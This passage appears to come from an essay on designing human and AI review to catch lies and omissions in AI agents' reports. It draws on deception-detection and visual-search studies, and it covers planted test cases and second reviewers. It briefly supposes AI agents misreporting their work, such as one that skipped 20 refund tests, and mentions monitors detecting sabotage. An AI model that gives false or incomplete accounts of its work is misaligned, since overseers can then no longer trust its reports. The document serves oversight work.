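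All of this research concerns visual search, and judging statements may be different. When Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of honest statements, judges seemed about equally ready to believe a statement whatever the share was. Unlike weighing an argument, scanning a long log for a skipped test is close to visual search. If the effect carries over, reviewers will catch a smaller share of rare lies than suggested by experiments in which half the statements are lies.

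### Do people make good use of a lie detector?

People given a detector's verdict tend to judge less accurately than the detector would alone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to rate ten short accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation. Each account appeared beside a rating presented as an AI's. The researchers had set these ratings themselves, making them correct 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

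The accurate aid had an AUC (the ranking score used for polygraphs and probes) of 0.90 by itself, but the people who used it scored only 0.76. People who used the poor aid scored 0.57, not significantly better than the aid's own 0.54.

Participants were particularly reluctant to accept accusations. When the accurate aid rated an account as a lie, their own ratings were on average 17 points closer to "truthful" than the aid's on a 100-point scale. When it rated an account as true, their ratings were only 3 points closer to "lie". They also departed further from the aid when it was more confident. Part of this may be an artefact, because a rating near the end of the scale can move little except towards the middle, but that wouldn't explain why people resisted accusations more than verdicts of truth.

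People also hesitated to accuse when they had money at stake. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 2,040 people each judged whether one statement about somebody's weekend plans was true. They knew that half of the statements were lies, and they earned a bonus for judging correctly. An accusation could cost the person who wrote the statement a bonus.

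| Judges' access to the algorithm | Statements they called lies | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 46% |
| Always saw its verdict | 30% | 56% |
| Could pay 5 pence for its verdict | 32% | 51% |
| Algorithm alone | 64% | 67% |

Judges who saw a verdict without asking for it accepted 87% of "true" verdicts but only 40% of "lie" verdicts. When judges could choose, about a third paid for a verdict, and they accepted 94% of "true" verdicts and 85% of "lie" verdicts. These buyers were probably not just more suspicious to begin with, because in another group, people who asked for a verdict but were refused one did not accuse significantly more often than people who hadn't asked.

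Reviewers may be less reluctant to accuse an AI system than a person, since an AI has no reputation or bonus to lose in the ordinary sense, but these experiments didn't test that. Reviewers can also trust an automated verdict too much. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in AI outputs with the help of an AI assistant. They relied on the assistant too heavily when they saw its label, confidence and explanation. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

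Using the detector to choose which outputs people check, without showing them its score while they check, could reduce both problems. None of these studies tested that arrangement as a whole. But Jain and colleagues found that using the AI rater's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with people's gave better results than relying on either alone.

### Can an AI judge do the job?

Language models have no social reason to avoid accusing people, but they don't judge human lies reliably either. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, report 12 studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. When people talked about their friends, the model called 71.7% of the statements true and was right 57.7% of the time. When people denied cheating in an interrogation, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be liars. In one of the studies,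 it recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, according to Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?*

That leaning leads to many wrong judgments when most people are honest. When the researchers used a realistic share of lies, the model was right about only 15.9% of interviews, which people judge with over 70% accuracy.

Giving a model a theory of deception affects how often it calls statements lies, but has little effect on how well it detects them. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), four models judged 700 statements using the principles of seven theories. In half of the runs, they could also consult passages from each theory's publications. The models were right in 54.6% of 39,200 judgements, almost exactly the human average, and the passages made no significant difference to accuracy.

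Accuracy ranged from 51% to 59% depending on the theory, but the share of statements the models called true ranged from 32% to 88%. The lowest share came from a theory that honest people give details someone can check, and the highest from truth-default theory. Telling an AI reviewer to be more sceptical may therefore make it catch more lies but also raise more false alarms.

None of the four is a leading current model, and all four had only the statement to judge. AI monitors that can read an agent's actions have done much better at finding sabotage. For AI monitors, as for people, access to evidence probably matters more than instructions about how liars behave.

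### Verifying claims

A review form would be better if it had the reviewer list the claims that matter and record what she compared each one with, rather than asking "Does this report seem honest?" People get that kind of judgement right about 54% of the time. For the agent that skipped 20 refund tests, she would have to look for the log entry showing that those tests ran.

Without such instructions, reviewers may check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some never obtained evidence that would have revealed the problem, and some misread the evidence they had. This suggests that before running a check, a reviewer should know what result would show that the claim is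 false. The study didn't compare forms of instruction, so the advice to verify claims instead of judging sincerity is an inference from this study and from research on human lie detection.

To catch omissions, the form also needs a question that starts from the record, such as "What happened in this log that is missing from the report?" AI reviewers seem to need particular help finding omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions.

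People may be less likely to miss omissions in particular, but they still miss many. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors, only a quarter to a third of the time.

### Records and time

Jain and colleagues' results support giving reviewers evidence, at least for checking facts. The case for giving them more time is weaker. Chen and Howe report that making people look for longer doesn't reduce misses in difficult visual searches. Wen and colleagues' reviewers used their full three minutes on the questions and still approved most of the wrong answers from the trained models. Reviewers need enough time to consult the records, but extra time helps little if they spend it rereading a persuasive report.

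An organisation can measure whether reviewers check anything. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) does this with an AI reviewer that checks short financial reports, some of which contain one wrong figure. The reviewer can look up lines in the companies' accounts, and the software counts how many it looks up. An organisation could similarly count the log files a human reviewer opens. The count wouldn't show that she understood them, but an approval from someone who opened none deserves little weight.

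Checking everything this way takes a lot of work, and you can't tell from a system's accuracy alone how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability for both, people had to review 39.2% of one system's outputs and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 outputs.

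If reviewers check only the outputs a detector flags, they learn nothing about the lies it misses. Checking a random sample of the unflagged outputs is a useful precaution, but a poor way to measure rare misses. In the middle row of the first table, 20 lies remain among 9,425 unflagged outputs. A random sample of 500 would contain about one of them on average, and would have about a one-in-three chance of containing none.

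### Planting known cases

Planting false reports among the real ones gives a much better measure of what reviewers miss. The organisation also needs to include thoroughly checked honest reports so that it can count false alarms. If reviewers miss 15 of 50 planted lies, their true miss rate for lies of that kind is probably between 19% and 44%. If they miss 60 of 200, the range narrows to 24% to 37%.

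Planted errors are well tested as a way to measure AI review, as in the studies with the doctors and the psychology papers. It is less certain that they make reviewers better at finding real errors, and the evidence for that comes from visual search. For example, in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find rare letters among similar ones. They sometimes inserted a display that was certain to contain a target, and told students afterwards where it was. In one experiment, the inserted displays raised detection in the real displays from 68% to 76%, with no significant change in false alarms.

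The benefit depended on what the researchers had planted. Students searching for T and O got no better at finding one letter when the planted displays contained only the other. Eye tracking suggested that planting drew their attention towards items resembling the planted letter, without making them search more thoroughly. A reviewer who often sees planted reports of skipped tests might become better at spotting skipped tests but no better at spotting invented citations. Organisations should plant many kinds of deception, and shouldn't assume that reviewers who catch those will also catch kinds nobody thought to plant.

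Planting may also just make people more willing to report a problem. Chen and Howe compared two ways of using the same number of readings in a simulated cancer search. In one, two people read each image. In the other, one person read each image, and the time saved was spent on planted targets. In their more realistic experiment, planting raised both the share of targets found and the number of false alarms, so people were about equally good at telling images with targets from images without them. In the other experiment, people took 23 seconds to decide that an image contained no target when targets were planted, compared with 14 seconds under double reading. Chen and Howe had hoped to recommend planting for a clinical trial, but decided that the results didn't justify one.

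Planting can work as a routine, as it does in airport security. Many countries require a system that projects images of guns or explosives into the X-rays of passengers' bags, then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training. Reviewing 200 planted AI reports at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours, and writing convincing ones could take much longer. The organisation would also have to make sure nobody acted on a planted report, as Evans and colleagues did by keeping their planted mammograms out of the official records.

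### Second opinions

A second reviewer can reduce misses or false alarms, depending on how the organisation combines the two verdicts. Suppose that two checks each catch 80% of the 100 lies and flag 5% of the 9,900 honest outputs, and that their errors are unrelated:

| Rule | Lies caught | Honest outputs flagged | Share of flags that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 80 | 495 | 14% |
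| Investigate if either check flags the output | 96 | 965 | 9% |
| Investigate only if both do | 64 | 25 | 72% |

When a missed lie could do serious harm, it makes sense to investigate any output that either check flags. Investigating only outputs that both checks flag saves a great deal of work but misses more than a third of the lies. Either way, the benefit shrinks if the checks tend to make the same mistakes.

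Combining different AI reviewers has worked well for finding errors. Litvak's best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. But Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which could have accumulated too. If five systems each wrongly flagged 5% of honest outputs, independently of one another, together they would flag about 23%.

People can make the same mistakes even if they never discuss a case. In Wolfe's searches, when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that people who all see the same low share of positive cases can develop the same bias, so averaging their answers doesn't remove it. Two reviewers who have both just approved 300 honest reports may both be too ready to approve the next one. Giving one of them a batch with more planted lies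 might help, but none of these studies tested this on AI review.

It is easier to keep one reviewer from influencing the other. The second reviewer should get the output and the records without the model's explanation of its own conduct, just as a copy of a model asked for a second opinion should. She also shouldn't see the first reviewer's verdict. Both recommendations are inferences. A fully independent second review roughly doubles the cost, so it makes most sense for outputs that could do serious damage if they were false.
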